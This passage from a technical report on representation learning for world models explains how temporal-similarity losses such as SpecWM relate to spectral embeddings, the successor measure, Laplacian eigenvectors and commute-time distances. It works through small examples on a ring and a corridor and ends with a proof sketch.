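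| Frame 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| Frame 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Frame 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.14 | 0.44 |

Every row now sums to zero. The target now depends on the clip, so the same two states can have different targets in clips that continue differently.

The encoder then embeds the frames, and the program computes the inner product of every pair of embeddings in the clip. It centres this matrix in the same way and penalises its squared difference from the target. It divides each clip's error by the mean squared size of that clip's target, so that clips with larger targets don't dominate, and averages over clips. If all the embeddings were identical, their centred inner products would be zero and the error would be as large as the target. The graded target therefore prevents collapse without negative pairs.

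SpecWM also trains the predictor that its planner uses, because matching similarities doesn't teach the model what an action does. This training raises the cosine between the predicted embedding of the next frame and the actual one. It updates the encoder as well as the predictor, so the embedding has to be predictable as well as match the time gaps. With prediction alone, the encoder could collapse to giving every frame the same embedding, which is trivial to predict. Because of the predictor, the complete model learns from recorded actions, even though the similarity target uses only time.

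Pairs of frames from different trajectories have no target similarity. Distant frames within one trajectory mostly have none either, because they rarely share a clip, although in one environment training adds some distant frames. The similarity loss therefore doesn't determine where one clip's embeddings lie relative to another's. Rotating all of a clip's embeddings together about the origin changes neither their inner products nor the loss.

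The encoder mainly determines where clips sit relative to each other, because all clips share it. It gives the same image the same vector wherever that image occurs, so a clip that runs from A to B and another that runs from B to C must meet at the vector for B. Images that look alike will often get similar vectors too, though this isn't guaranteed. The shared predictor also encourages consistency, because prediction is easier if pushing a block changes the embedding in a similar way in every clip.

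Molin and colleagues see the missing targets as freedom for the model to form its own abstractions. Nair and colleagues and *MOOSS* instead push frames from different trajectories apart. This gives every pair a target, but the target is sometimes wrong. For example, two recordings of the same drawer opening may contain almost identical states, which the loss still pushes apart. The loss also rewards the encoder for recognising which recording a frame came from. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) counters this shortcut by drawing some negatives from the same trajectory.

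### Other ways for states to be alike

Temporal similarity often agrees with visual similarity, because a scene seldom changes much from one frame to the next. The two measures differ for identical hotel rooms on different floors. If a robot takes 20 steps to get from one room to the other in a SpecWM clip, the target similarity is exp(−20/7), or 0.06 before centring. But an encoder that sees one image at a time must give both rooms the same vector, which makes them as similar as a room is to itself. More training cannot remove this error, because the encoder needs more information, such as earlier frames that show the lift.

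*Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) addresses the reverse case, in which frames look alike but need different embeddings. Several cameras film the same scene, such as someone pouring a drink. Training pulls together the embeddings of frames taken at the same moment from different angles, and pushes apart those of frames taken by the same camera at slightly different moments. These neighbouring frames look so alike that the network can separate them only by detecting details such as the level of the liquid or the pose of the hand. Neighbours in time are therefore negatives, the opposite of their role in SpecWM. The minimum gap between a frame and its negatives is a design choice, and *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) reimplements the method with negatives at least 30 steps away.

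Image augmentation crops, recolours or flips an image, and training treats two altered copies of the same image as a positive pair. The designer chooses the alterations and so decides which changes are irrelevant. A robot arm reaching left looks like the mirror image of the same arm reaching right, so an encoder trained with horizontal flips learns to give the two postures similar vectors. The arm may need many time steps to swing from one side to the other, in which case temporal similarity gives the postures dissimilar vectors. Some methods combine the two signals by augmenting frames that are close in time.

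Bisimulation compares states by their rewards and their futures. Echchahed and Castro give its distance as

d(x, y) = maxₐ [(1 − c)|R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + c W(p(·|x, a), p(·|y, a))]

where R is the reward, c is a weight between 0 and 1, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance needed to move one distribution of next states onto the other. Since W itself measures distance with d, the calculation starts from a guess and repeats until d stops changing. In its usual discounted form, which sets c to γ and leaves out the factor 1 − c, the distance bounds the difference between the optimal values of two states. Temporal similarity has no such guarantee, because two successive states can have very different rewards.

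Suppose the ring has a reward at A, and the distance follows the walker's fixed policy instead of taking the maximum over actions. B and D have the same reward, and from either one the walker stays with probability 1/2 and goes to A or C with probability 1/4 each. Matching A with A and C with C adds nothing to the distance, so only the case where the walker stays can contribute. The distance between B and D is therefore at most c/2 times itself, so it must be zero, even though the walker needs at least two steps to get from one to the other. With the maximum over actions, the distance is positive, because a clockwise move leads from D to A but from B to C. Lax bisimulation, a variant that may match different actions, pairs the clockwise move at D with the anticlockwise move at B, which makes the distance zero again.

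Bisimulation also depends on rewards. If the ring had none, all four states would be at distance zero from each other and could share one vector. Echchahed and Castro note that sparse rewards can cause this kind of collapse in practice. If the reward moves from A to B, the distance between B and D is no longer zero, but their temporal similarity stays the same unless the walker changes its policy in response.

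## Spectral embeddings and what their distances mean

SpecWM trains a network so that inner products of embeddings match a table of similarities. When the table is small enough to write down, linear algebra gives the best embedding directly. This is the spectral embedding, and its coordinates come from the table's eigenvectors.

### From similarities to coordinates

Let S be a symmetric matrix whose entry S(x, y) is the similarity of states x and y. Its eigenvalues are real, and we can choose eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … that have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. In terms of these,

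S(x, y) = λ₁u₁(x)u₁(y) + λ₂u₂(x)u₂(y) + …

with the largest eigenvalues first. If no eigenvalue is negative, the spectral embedding with d coordinates gives state x the vector

h(x) = (√λ₁ u₁(x), …, √λ_d u_d(x))

The inner product h(x)·h(y) is then the first d terms of the sum, and with all the terms it equals S(x, y).

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other choice of d coordinates gives inner products closer to S in total squared error. The inner products of d-dimensional vectors form a matrix whose columns all lie in some d-dimensional subspace. The best approximation to S within a given subspace is the projection of its columns, and the squared entries of this projection add up to w₁λ₁² + w₂λ₂² + …, where wᵢ is the squared length of the projection of uᵢ. The error decreases as this total increases. Each wᵢ is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to d, so the total is largest when the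 d largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. This happens when the first d eigenvectors span the subspace, and the remaining error is the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues.

### One set of eigenvectors for P and M

The eigenvectors of the successor matrix are easy to find from those of P. If Pf = λf, each further step multiplies f by λ again, so P^k f = λ^k f. The discounted sum is

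Mf = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …)f = f/(1 − γλ)

An eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ is therefore an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ), which Seabrook and Wiskott prove for Markov chains in general. On the ring with γ = 0.8, the values are as follows:

| Eigenvector (A, B, C, D) | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of M |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1/2 | 5/3 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1/2 | 5/3 |
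| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

The two middle eigenvectors place the states at the corners of the square from the first section. The last eigenvector alternates in sign around the ring, so its value changes whenever the walker moves.

If we keep the first three eigenvectors and drop the alternating one, the inner products are 25/12 for a state with itself, 5/4 for neighbours and 5/12 for opposite states. The corresponding entries of M are 7/3, 1 and 2/3. Each of the sixteen entries is off by 1/4, so the total squared error is 1, the square of the dropped eigenvalue. The constant eigenvector adds 5/4 to every inner product but doesn't change any distance, so most methods leave it out and keep only the two eigenvectors that place the states at the corners of a square.

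Dropping one of the middle eigenvectors as well would be a mistake. Keeping only the constant and the horizontal coordinate would give B and D the same vector. Keeping the vertical coordinate instead would give A and C the same vector, with the same total error. When two eigenvalues are equal, it is safer to keep both eigenvectors or neither.

Changing the discount changes only the weights of the coordinates. With γ = 0, M is the identity matrix and all four of its eigenvalues are 1. With γ = 0.99, they are 100, 1.98, 1.98 and 1. For γ > 0, a larger real eigenvalue of P gives a larger eigenvalue of M, so the coordinates stay in the same order, but a longer horizon gives relatively more weight to those that vary slowly.

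M is symmetric on the ring because all the states are equally common. In general, a reversible chain has a symmetric successor density but not a symmetric M. If each eigenvector f of P has a mean square of 1 under the stationary distribution, and different ones are uncorrelated in the same sense, then

M(x, y)/μ(y) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)fᵢ(y)/(1 − γλᵢ)

For reversible chains, a single encoder can represent the density with inner products. This representation no longer applies to chains that mostly run one way, which usually have complex eigenvalues.

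### The Laplacian and graph drawing

When P is symmetric, the graph Laplacian is L = I − P. It has the same eigenvectors as P, but each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 − λ, so the leading eigenvectors of P are the eigenvectors of L with the lowest eigenvalues. On the ring, the Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. When P isn't symmetric, Wu and colleagues replace P with their two-way affinity.

Other papers define the Laplacian of a graph of states as L = D − A, where A contains the weight of the connection between each pair of states and D has the total weight of each state's connections on its diagonal. If every connection on the ring has weight 1, this definition multiplies all the eigenvalues by 4 and doesn't change the eigenvectors. If some states have more connections than others, the eigenvectors can differ too.

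Giorgi and colleagues explain that the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of separate pieces in the graph, and that the second smallest eigenvalue of a connected graph is related to how well connected it is. A graph of two large rooms joined by a narrow door has a small second eigenvalue.

When a coordinate is scaled to have a mean square of 1, its Laplacian eigenvalue is half its mean squared change per step of the walker. For example, the horizontal coordinate of the ring, scaled to √2 × (1, 0, −1, 0), changes by √2 when the walker moves and stays the same otherwise. The walker moves half the time, so the mean squared change is 1 and the eigenvalue is 1/2.

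This makes it possible to find the eigenvectors without ever writing down L. The graph-drawing objective looks for d coordinates that minimise

G = ½ E[Σₖ (fₖ(x) − fₖ(x′))²]

where x′ is the state after x, and the coordinates must be orthonormal under the stationary distribution. The first condition keeps neighbours in time close together. The second prevents collapse and stops the coordinates from repeating one another. The smallest possible value of G is the sum of the d lowest Laplacian eigenvalues, which the lowest d eigenvectors achieve.

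Mahadevan introduced these eigenvectors to reinforcement learning in 2005 as "proto-value functions", meant to be general-purpose building blocks for value functions, and developed the approach with Maggioni in 2007. Computing them meant decomposing a matrix with a row for every state, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of states. Wu and colleagues instead trained a network on the graph-drawing objective, using sampled states and transitions. In a four-room gridworld with 152 states, their method came closer to the best possible value of G than two earlier methods based on matrix decomposition, whether the network received the state's index, its position or an image.

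However, the objective does not determine the individual coordinates. Consider a walker in a corridor of five states. At each step it moves left with probability 1/4, moves right with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays where it is. It also stays put if a wall blocks its move. The lowest eigenvector after the constant falls steadily along the corridor, and its eigenvalue is about 0.10. The next is high at both ends and low in the middle, with an eigenvalue of about 0.35. Together they contribute 0.44 to G. If we rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees, each becomes an even mixture of the two eigenvectors and contributes 0.22. The sum is still 0.44, so training does not favor the eigenvectors over the mixtures.

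*Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) removes the tie by giving the coordinates decreasing weights. With weights 2 and 1, the loss is 2 × 0.10 + 0.35 (about 0.54 using unrounded values) for the eigenvectors in the right order and 0.66 for the mixtures. In tests with ten coordinates, the average similarity between learned coordinates and true eigenvectors (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.239 to 0.991 in one gridworld and from 0.255 to 0.779 in a continuous maze. The proof that the solution is unique requires all the eigenvalues to be different. On the ring, where two are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of the square give the same loss.

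The proof also assumes exact orthonormality, whereas neural networks are trained with a penalty for violating it. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) shows that gradient descent with this penalty can still leave the eigenvectors rotated. The best penalty strength varied between environments, and earlier work chose it by comparing results with the true eigenvectors, which are unknown in real applications.

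The objective Gomez and colleagues propose requires each coordinate to be orthogonal only to the ones before it. The first coordinate is therefore learned independently of the others, the second depends only on the first, and so on. Extra variables enforce these constraints during training and converge to values proportional to the eigenvalues, so the method recovers the eigenvalues as well. Gomez and colleagues compared it with the 2021 objective in 12 grid environments, using 60 random seeds. Their method recovered the eigenvectors closely in all but one environment, and significantly more accurately than the 2021 objective in nine.

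Rotation preserves distances and inner products, so these corrections do not help a planner that uses only those quantities. They matter for methods that use single coordinates, for example as rewards for exploration, and for methods that rescale each coordinate by its eigenvalue.

### Slow feature analysis

Graph drawing and slow feature analysis both find uncorrelated outputs that change as little as possible from one step to the next. Seabrook and Wiskott connect slow feature analysis to the successor representation for one-hot inputs, which are vectors with a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere.

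A linear function of a one-hot vector simply gives each state x a number w(x). For outputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared change per step is 2(1 − C), where C is the correlation between successive outputs, so the slowest output is the one with the highest correlation. Over a long recording, the average product of outputs τ steps apart approaches

Σ μ(x) w(x) P^τ(x, y) w(y)

summed over all pairs of states. For a reversible chain, maximising this with τ = 1 and a fixed variance leads to the equation Pw = λw. A variant of slow feature analysis adds up the correlations at every lag with weight γ^τ, which replaces P^τ with M and leads to Mw = λw. The two equations have the same solutions because of the eigenvalue map from P to M. If the chain isn't reversible, slow feature analysis in effect averages it with its own time reversal, and the two versions can have different solutions.

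Seabrook and Wiskott checked the result on a million random steps in a 15-by-10 gridworld. The slowest output after the constant had a one-step correlation of 0.99 and a discounted sum of 4.81 with γ = 0.8. This agrees with the eigenvalue map, since 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.99) is 4.81. For the output that alternated most between neighbouring cells, the correlation was −0.6 and the sum was 0.68, which also agree with the map. With camera images as input, slow feature analysis could produce the same outputs only if its functions were flexible enough to give every state its own number.

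The outputs in the gridworld look like waves running along its length and width, and their products form regular grids of high and low values. Neuroscientists became interested in both methods because these patterns resemble the activity of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal explores. The patterns match only partly, because recorded grid cells typically fire in a triangular pattern, while the products of waves in a rectangular room look more like a chessboard. Each column of M has a single peak that fades with distance, so it looks more like the activity of a place cell, which fires around one location.

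### Distance and reachability

Wu and colleagues wanted an embedding whose distances roughly correspond to how easily an agent can get from one state to another. In a gridworld with two rooms, distances in their embedding followed the route through the door. The claim that these distances reflect time or reachability is still common. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) repeats it, and *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses distance in a graph-drawing embedding as a metric on state-action pairs.

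The claim is false for the five-state corridor. With the two lowest non-constant eigenvectors as coordinates, state 3 is at distance 1.29 from state 1, while states 4 and 5 are both at distance 1.20. An agent that walked from the middle of the corridor to the far end would appear to get closer to state 1. This happens because the second coordinate is high at both ends and has the same weight as the first, although it is less informative about distant parts of the corridor.

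Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same fault in larger mazes. In their counterexample, state A is clearly closer to the goal than state B, but the embedding places A farther from the goal. They also followed paths to the goal in two gridworlds and two continuous mazes, and found that the embedding distance to the goal rose along parts of these paths. A reward based on this distance would penalize the agent on those parts for moving toward the goal.

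Their correction is to divide each coordinate by the square root of its Laplacian eigenvalue. In the corridor, this shrinks the second coordinate relative to the first by a factor of about 1.9. The table gives the distances from state 1 when the eigenvectors have length 1:

| Distance from state 1 to state | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates, unscaled | 0.74 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
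| Two coordinates, scaled | 1.41 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 3.89 |
| All coordinates, unscaled | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| All coordinates, scaled | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| Commute time in steps | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Without scaling, adding the remaining coordinates makes the distances less informative. A full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 forms an orthogonal matrix, whose rows are also perpendicular and of length 1. Each row holds the coordinates of one state, so any two states are √2 apart and the distances contain no information about the corridor.

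With scaling and all the coordinates, distance is proportional to the square root of the commute time, which is the average number of steps the walker needs to go from one state to the other and back. Wang and colleagues derive this from a known formula for the Laplacian's pseudo-inverse. The successor matrix offers another route. With T as the hitting time from x to y, the earlier relation M(x, y) = E[γ^T] × M(y, y) gives

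[M(y, y) − M(x, y)]/μ(y) = (1 − E[γ^T]) × M(y, y)/μ(y)

As γ approaches 1, the first factor on the right behaves like (1 − γ)E[T]. The second behaves like 1/(1 − γ), because over a long horizon the walker makes a share μ(y) of its 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to y. Their product approaches E[T], the average hitting time. Adding the same expression for the way back gives the commute time. For a reversible chain, the expansion of the successor density turns the left-hand sides into a sum of squares:

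commute time = Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y))²/(1 − λᵢ)

The commute time between x and y is the squared distance between them after dividing each coordinate by the square root of its Laplacian eigenvalue, 1 − λᵢ. On the ring, it is 12 steps for neighbours and 16 for opposite states, twice the hitting times of 6 and 8 from the second section. Spectral embeddings of the successor density have nearly the same distances when γ is close to 1. Even at γ = 0.8, the squared distances on the ring are 10.7 and 13.3.

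Wang and colleagues also show that classical multidimensional scaling, a standard way of drawing a map from a table of distances, produces the same scaled embedding when applied to the commute times. The method double-centres the table of squared distances, as SpecWM does with its similarity targets, then multiplies the result by −1/2 and takes its spectral embedding.

Wang and colleagues warn that the gap between two states in a trajectory varies too much as an estimate of commute time to train distances on directly. The gaps between A and C in the sixteen-letter run varied in this way.

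Wang and colleagues tested whether the scaling helps an agent learn with reward shaping, which adds a guiding reward when the original reward is uninformative until the agent reaches its goal. They learned ten-dimensional embeddings from random exploration, using 100,000 steps in the gridworlds and a million in the continuous mazes. The agent's reward was then an equal mixture of −1 at every step until it reached the goal and the negative of its embedding distance to the goal. They averaged the results over several goals in each environment, with ten runs per goal.

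Agents using the scaled distance reached the same performance in fewer than half the steps needed with the unscaled distance. They also did better than agents using straight-line distance or no shaping. Replacing the learned embeddings with exact ones made little difference for either distance, so poor training did not explain the unscaled distance's weaker results. Performance improved as the number of coordinates rose from 2 to 10 and then levelled off, even though the gridworlds had 391 and 611 states.

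This is good evidence for scaling in mazes where the agent can retrace its steps. Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, have since used the scaled distance to choose subgoals and score candidate actions. But commute time depends on how the behaviour policy wanders, so it may differ from the time a purposeful agent would need. It also adds the two directions together, so the embedding contains only the total. In the corridor, the total between states 1 and 2 is 20 steps. The walker takes 4 steps on average to get from state 1 to state 2 but 16 to get back, because it often drifts towards the far end first.

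Commute time can also stop reflecting the layout of a large environment. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, prove that in many large, well-connected graphs the commute time between two states depends almost entirely on how many connections each has. There are so many paths that the walker's starting point has effectively no influence by the time it gets near its target, so the commute time reflects only how long it takes to hit the exact state. In their simulations, about a thousand states were often enough to produce this effect.

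Suppose a walker moves between two halls with 500 positions each. At every step it jumps to a random position, in its current hall with probability 0.9 and in the other with probability 0.1. The walker takes 1,000 steps on average to reach a particular position from elsewhere in the same hall, and 1,008 from the other hall. The commute times are 2,000 and 2,016 steps, so the scaled distances differ by only 0.4%, although the walker usually stays in the same hall for several steps at a time.

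The gridworlds in the reward-shaping experiment avoid this problem because each cell has at most four neighbours, and narrow doorways also help prevent it. A robot with many joints may be more susceptible, since each posture can have a great many neighbours, and von Luxburg and colleagues report that the effect is stronger for data with many dimensions. In the two halls, using fewer coordinates solves the problem. The lowest non-constant eigenvector has one value throughout the first hall and another throughout the second, while the other 998 describe only differences between individual positions.

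## How temporal similarity leads to the successor measure

An encoder has only one vector for each state, so training on temporal similarity makes it fit an average over many recorded moments. The loss determines which average it fits. The table gives the score each kind of training would reach with unlimited data and no limit on the embedding.

| Training | Ideal score for x and x′ |
|---|---|
| Squared contrastive loss on successive states | P(x, x′)/μ(x′) |
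| The same loss with random discounted gaps | (1 − γ)M(x, x′)/μ(x′) |
| InfoNCE with random discounted gaps | log[M(x, x′)/μ(x′)] plus a term that depends only on x |
| Regression on γ^\|i−j\| in trajectories of length T | for large T, about 1/T times a two-way successor density |
| Temporal-difference factorisation | M(x, x′)/μ(x′), with visits counted from step 1 |
| Latent self-prediction | (1 − γ)M(x, x′), under restrictive assumptions |

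### The squared contrastive loss

Write s(x, x′) for the inner product h(x)·h(x′). Two successive states are x and x′ with probability μ(x)P(x, x′), and two independent draws are x and x′ with probability μ(x)μ(x′). The loss of Morin and colleagues is therefore a sum over pairs of states:

L = Σ [−2μ(x)P(x, x′)s(x, x′) + μ(x)μ(x′)s(x, x′)²]

Completing the square for each pair gives

L = Σ μ(x)μ(x′)[s(x, x′) − P(x, x′)/μ(x′)]² − Σ μ(x)P(x, x′)²/μ(x′)

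The last sum does not depend on the embedding. Training therefore fits each inner product to P(x, x′)/μ(x′), which is how many times more likely x′ is right after x than at a random moment. On the ring, these ratios are 2 for a state with itself, 1 for a neighbour and 0 for the opposite state. The embedding with a constant coordinate and the two coordinates of the square has these inner products, so its loss of −1.5 is the lowest any embedding can reach.

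With fewer coordinates, the fit has to be approximate. Multiplying each bracket by √μ(x)√μ(x′) turns the first sum into the squared error between two matrices. One has the entries √μ(x) s(x, x′) √μ(x′), and the other is the normalised transition matrix, with entries √(μ(x)/μ(x′)) P(x, x′). For a reversible chain the normalised matrix is symmetric, and the Eckart–Young theorem says that its leading eigenvectors give the best approximation. Dividing these by √μ(x) produces eigenvectors of P, so the best embedding is

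h(x) = (√λ₁ f₁(x), …, √λ_d f_d(x))

up to a rotation, where each fᵢ has a mean square of 1 under μ.

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced this loss for still images. Each positive pair is two altered copies of one image, and the graph connects any two images that could be copies of the same original. If the graph has clusters with few connections between them, and the embedding has more dimensions than there are clusters, a linear classifier on the embedding has a small error. Morin and colleagues replaced this graph with the transitions of a Markov chain.

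The Eckart–Young argument needs the leading eigenvalues to be positive, because a matrix of inner products has no negative eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are always positive in the image setting, where the two copies are independent draws from one original, but they may not be for a Markov chain. For a walker on the ring that moves at every step, the ideal scores are 0 for a state with itself, 2 for a neighbour and 0 for the opposite state. No embedding can match these scores, because a state whose inner product with itself is 0 can't have an inner product of 2 with another state. The eigenvalues of P are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and only the 1 is usable. The best embedding therefore gives all four states the same vector, so it collapses even though the loss includes negative pairs.

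Longer gaps repair this. Pair x with the state k steps later, where the gap k has probability (1 − γ)γ^k, as in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The probability that x′ is the partner of x is then

(1 − γ)[I + γP + γ²P² + …](x, x′) = (1 − γ)M(x, x′)

The rest of the algebra stays the same, so the ideal score becomes (1 − γ)M(x, x′)/μ(x′), the successor density times a constant. The eigenvectors are unchanged, but an eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ), which is positive even when λ is −1. For the restless walker with γ = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/9, and the four states get different vectors. This requires allowing a gap of 0, because if the shortest gap is 1, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and −1/9, and the collapse returns. Whether a single encoder learns anything can therefore depend on whether visits are counted from step 0 or step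 1.

Using two encoders also avoids the problem, because φ(x)·ψ(x′) can have any sign and need not be symmetric. In *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use one encoder for a state and action and another for the next state. They show that the squared loss then finds the same subspace as a singular value decomposition, which can factorise matrices that aren't symmetric. They also warn that a finite number of coordinates limits which transition probabilities and values the representation can express.

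Morin and colleagues tested the one-step version on two small image datasets, the teapot at 400 angles and a gridworld. They collected trajectories with uniformly random actions, trained an image network with eight outputs, and fitted linear probes. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the eight directions in which the pixels vary most. The table shows R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains.

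| Probe target | PCA | Temporal contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine of the teapot's angle | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Position in the gridworld | 0.19 | 0.96 |

The theory predicts results close to these. On a ring of 400 states, the cosine and sine of the angle are the slowest eigenvectors after the constant, so ideal coordinates would score 1. In a grid with walls, the slowest eigenvector along each side is a half-wave that explains about 99% of the variance in position along that side. PCA probably does worse in the gridworld because moving the agent one cell changes about as many pixels as moving it across the room, whereas a teapot turned slightly looks almost the same as before. These are toy problems in which random actions cover every state and each state has one image. Morin and colleagues also treated their observations as draws from the stationary distribution without checking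 that the trajectories were long enough for this.

### InfoNCE learns a logarithm

In InfoNCE, the encoder has to pick the true partner of x from several candidates. If the partner comes from a random discounted gap and the others from μ, Bayes' rule makes the probability that candidate z is the partner proportional to (1 − γ)M(x, z)/μ(z). The loss gives z a probability proportional to exp s(x, z), and is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Hence

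s(x, z) = log[(1 − γ)M(x, z)/μ(z)] + c(x)

The term c(x) is arbitrary, because it raises the score of every candidate equally.

On the ring with γ = 0.8, the ratios inside the logarithm are 28/15, 4/5 and 8/15, so the scores are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.63, each plus c(x). If successive states were the positives, the ratio for opposite states would be 0 and its logarithm would be minus infinity, so training would push A and C apart for as long as it ran.

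If the embedding's inner products equalled the density itself, the value of a state would be a weighted sum of its coordinates, since V = MR adds up entries of M. Because the inner products equal the logarithm of the density, the program has to exponentiate each one before adding, so the value may not be a weighted sum of the coordinates. However, the logarithm is well suited to routes. If every path from x to z passes through a door, the average discount on arrival at z is the discount from x to the door times the discount from the door to z, and logarithms turn this product into a sum. The logarithm also separates distant states better. A squared loss barely distinguishes densities of 0.01 and 0.001, but their logarithms differ by 2.3.

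The two losses are nearly equal when scores are small. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) assumes centred embeddings and expands InfoNCE to second order, which gives the squared contrastive loss. The expansion in effect replaces log r with r − 1, a good approximation when the ratio r is near 1. For neighbours on the ring, the approximation gives −0.20 instead of −0.22, but for a state with itself it gives 0.87 instead of 0.62. It fails in a world with ten thousand equally common states, where a gap of 0 alone makes a state's ratio with itself at least 2,000 when γ = 0.8.

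The arbitrary term can matter when the first encoder also receives an action. *PRTS* (2026) writes it as c(s, a), which doesn't depend on the goal. The scores can then be used to compare goals for one action, but not actions for one goal, because each action may have its own c. Zheng and colleagues point out that the term can be estimated from many random negatives. The ratio averages 1 over states drawn from μ, so the average of exp s(x, z) is exp c(x). Another solution, used by Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) in *Three Steps at a Time*, is to classify each pair as true or random. With equally many true partners and random states, the best score is the logarithm of the ratio alone, so an agent can rank its actions by it.

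Researchers who study networks reached a similar formula from another direction. DeepWalk takes random walks on a graph, treats each walk as a sentence, and gives the nodes vectors with a method designed for words. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, prove that, as the walks grow longer, this method factorises the matrix with entries

log[(1/W) Σᵣ P^r(x, x′)/μ(x′)] − log b

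where r runs from 1 to the window size W, and b is the number of negatives per positive. This is the logarithm of a successor density with W equal weights in place of the discount. For words, an earlier result by Levy and Goldberg has the same form, with counts of how often two words occur near each other. Both results assume enough coordinates for every inner product to take its ideal value. Qiu and colleagues also built the matrix explicitly and factorised it, which improved on DeepWalk and a related method by up to 50% in standard network tasks.

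### Regression on the temporal kernel

SpecWM regresses inner products on γ^|i−j| instead. Molin and colleagues prove what the average target is in an idealised version of this training. A trajectory x₀, …, x_{T−1} starts from μ and follows one Markov chain. The program picks two time indices i and j independently and uniformly, and the loss is

L = E[(s(x_i, x_j) − γ^|i−j|)²]

The proof has seven steps.

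**1. Average the target.** For one pair of states, the inner product is a fixed number, while the target varies from one occurrence to the next. The mean squared difference between a fixed number and a varying one is the squared distance to the mean plus the variance. The variance doesn't depend on the embedding, so minimising L is the same as fitting s(x, x′) to

R_T(x, x′) = E[γ^|i−j| given x_i = x and x_j = x′]

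**2. Write it as a fraction.** By the definition of a conditional average, T·R_T = N/D, where

N = T·E[γ^|i−j| 1(x_i = x, x_j = x′)]
D = Pr(x_i = x, x_j = x′)

**3. Gap probabilities.** Let k = j − i. Of the T² ordered pairs (i, j), T − |k| have gap k, so the probability of gap k is (T − |k|)/T².

**4. Probability of the pair at each gap.** If k is zero or positive, the probability is μ(x)P^k(x, x′). If k is negative, x′ comes first, so the probability is μ(x′)P^|k|(x′, x).

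**5. Take the limit of N.** Adding over all gaps gives

N = μ(x)F_T(x, x′) + μ(x′)F_T(x′, x) − μ(x)1(x = x′)

with F_T = Σ (1 − k/T)γ^k P^k for k from 0 to T − 1. The subtraction is there because both sums include the gap 0. As T grows, each factor 1 − k/T approaches 1. No term exceeds γ^k, and the powers of γ have a finite sum, so the late terms can't upset the limit. F_T therefore approaches M.

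**6. Take the limit of D.** D contains the same sums without the discount or the extra factor T. As T grows, the weights (T − k)/T² for gaps k ≥ 0 add up to nearly 1/2 and spread over more gaps, while P^k(x, x′) approaches μ(x′) as k grows. The forward and backward halves of D therefore each approach μ(x)μ(x′)/2, so D approaches μ(x)μ(x′).

**7. Divide.** As T goes to infinity,

T·R_T(x, x′) → M(x, x′)/μ(x′) + M(x′, x)/μ(x) − 1(x = x′)/μ(x)

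For a reversible chain, the first two terms are equal, so the limit is 2M(x, x′)/μ(x′), minus 1/μ(x) when x = x′. For other chains, the target mixes the two directions, from x to x′ and from x′ to x.

Each premise does a particular job in the proof, and SpecWM's actual training satisfies few of them exactly.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it | In SpecWM's training |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Steps 2 and 7, which condition on exact states and divide by μ | Positions and angles vary continuously |
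| One fixed Markov policy | Step 4, which writes probabilities as powers of P | Recorded behaviour plus replays with noisy actions |
| Start drawn from μ | Step 4, which uses the same μ at every time index | At best approximate |
| Irreducible, aperiodic chain | Step 6, for the limit of P^k | Depends on the environment |
| T goes to infinity | Steps 5 and 6 | Clips of 23 frames |
| The encoder sees the state | Step 1, which assumes one inner product per pair of states | The encoder sees one image |
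| No centring | Step 1, which treats each pair separately | Centres both matrices |
| No tempering | Step 1, which starts from the target γ^\|i−j\| | None for the temporal target |

SpecWM tempers some of its other targets by raising the eigenvalues of the target matrix to a power so that a few large ones don't dominate. The walk doesn't need to be aperiodic. If a walker alternates between two halves of the ring, P^k never converges, but the average over many gaps in step 6 does.

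### From the target to a trained embedding

The theorem describes the target, but not whether an embedding can match it or whether a clip of 23 frames is near the limit. The arithmetic below was done for this report and doesn't come from Molin and colleagues.

On the ring with γ = 0.8, as the trajectory length T grows, T times the target approaches 44/3 for a state with itself, 8 for a neighbour and 16/3 for the opposite state, so the target shrinks like 1/T. With T = 1,000, it is about 0.015, 0.008 and 0.005 for these three pairs. But the theorem's encoder produces vectors of length 1, so every state has a similarity of 1 with itself, however long the trajectory.

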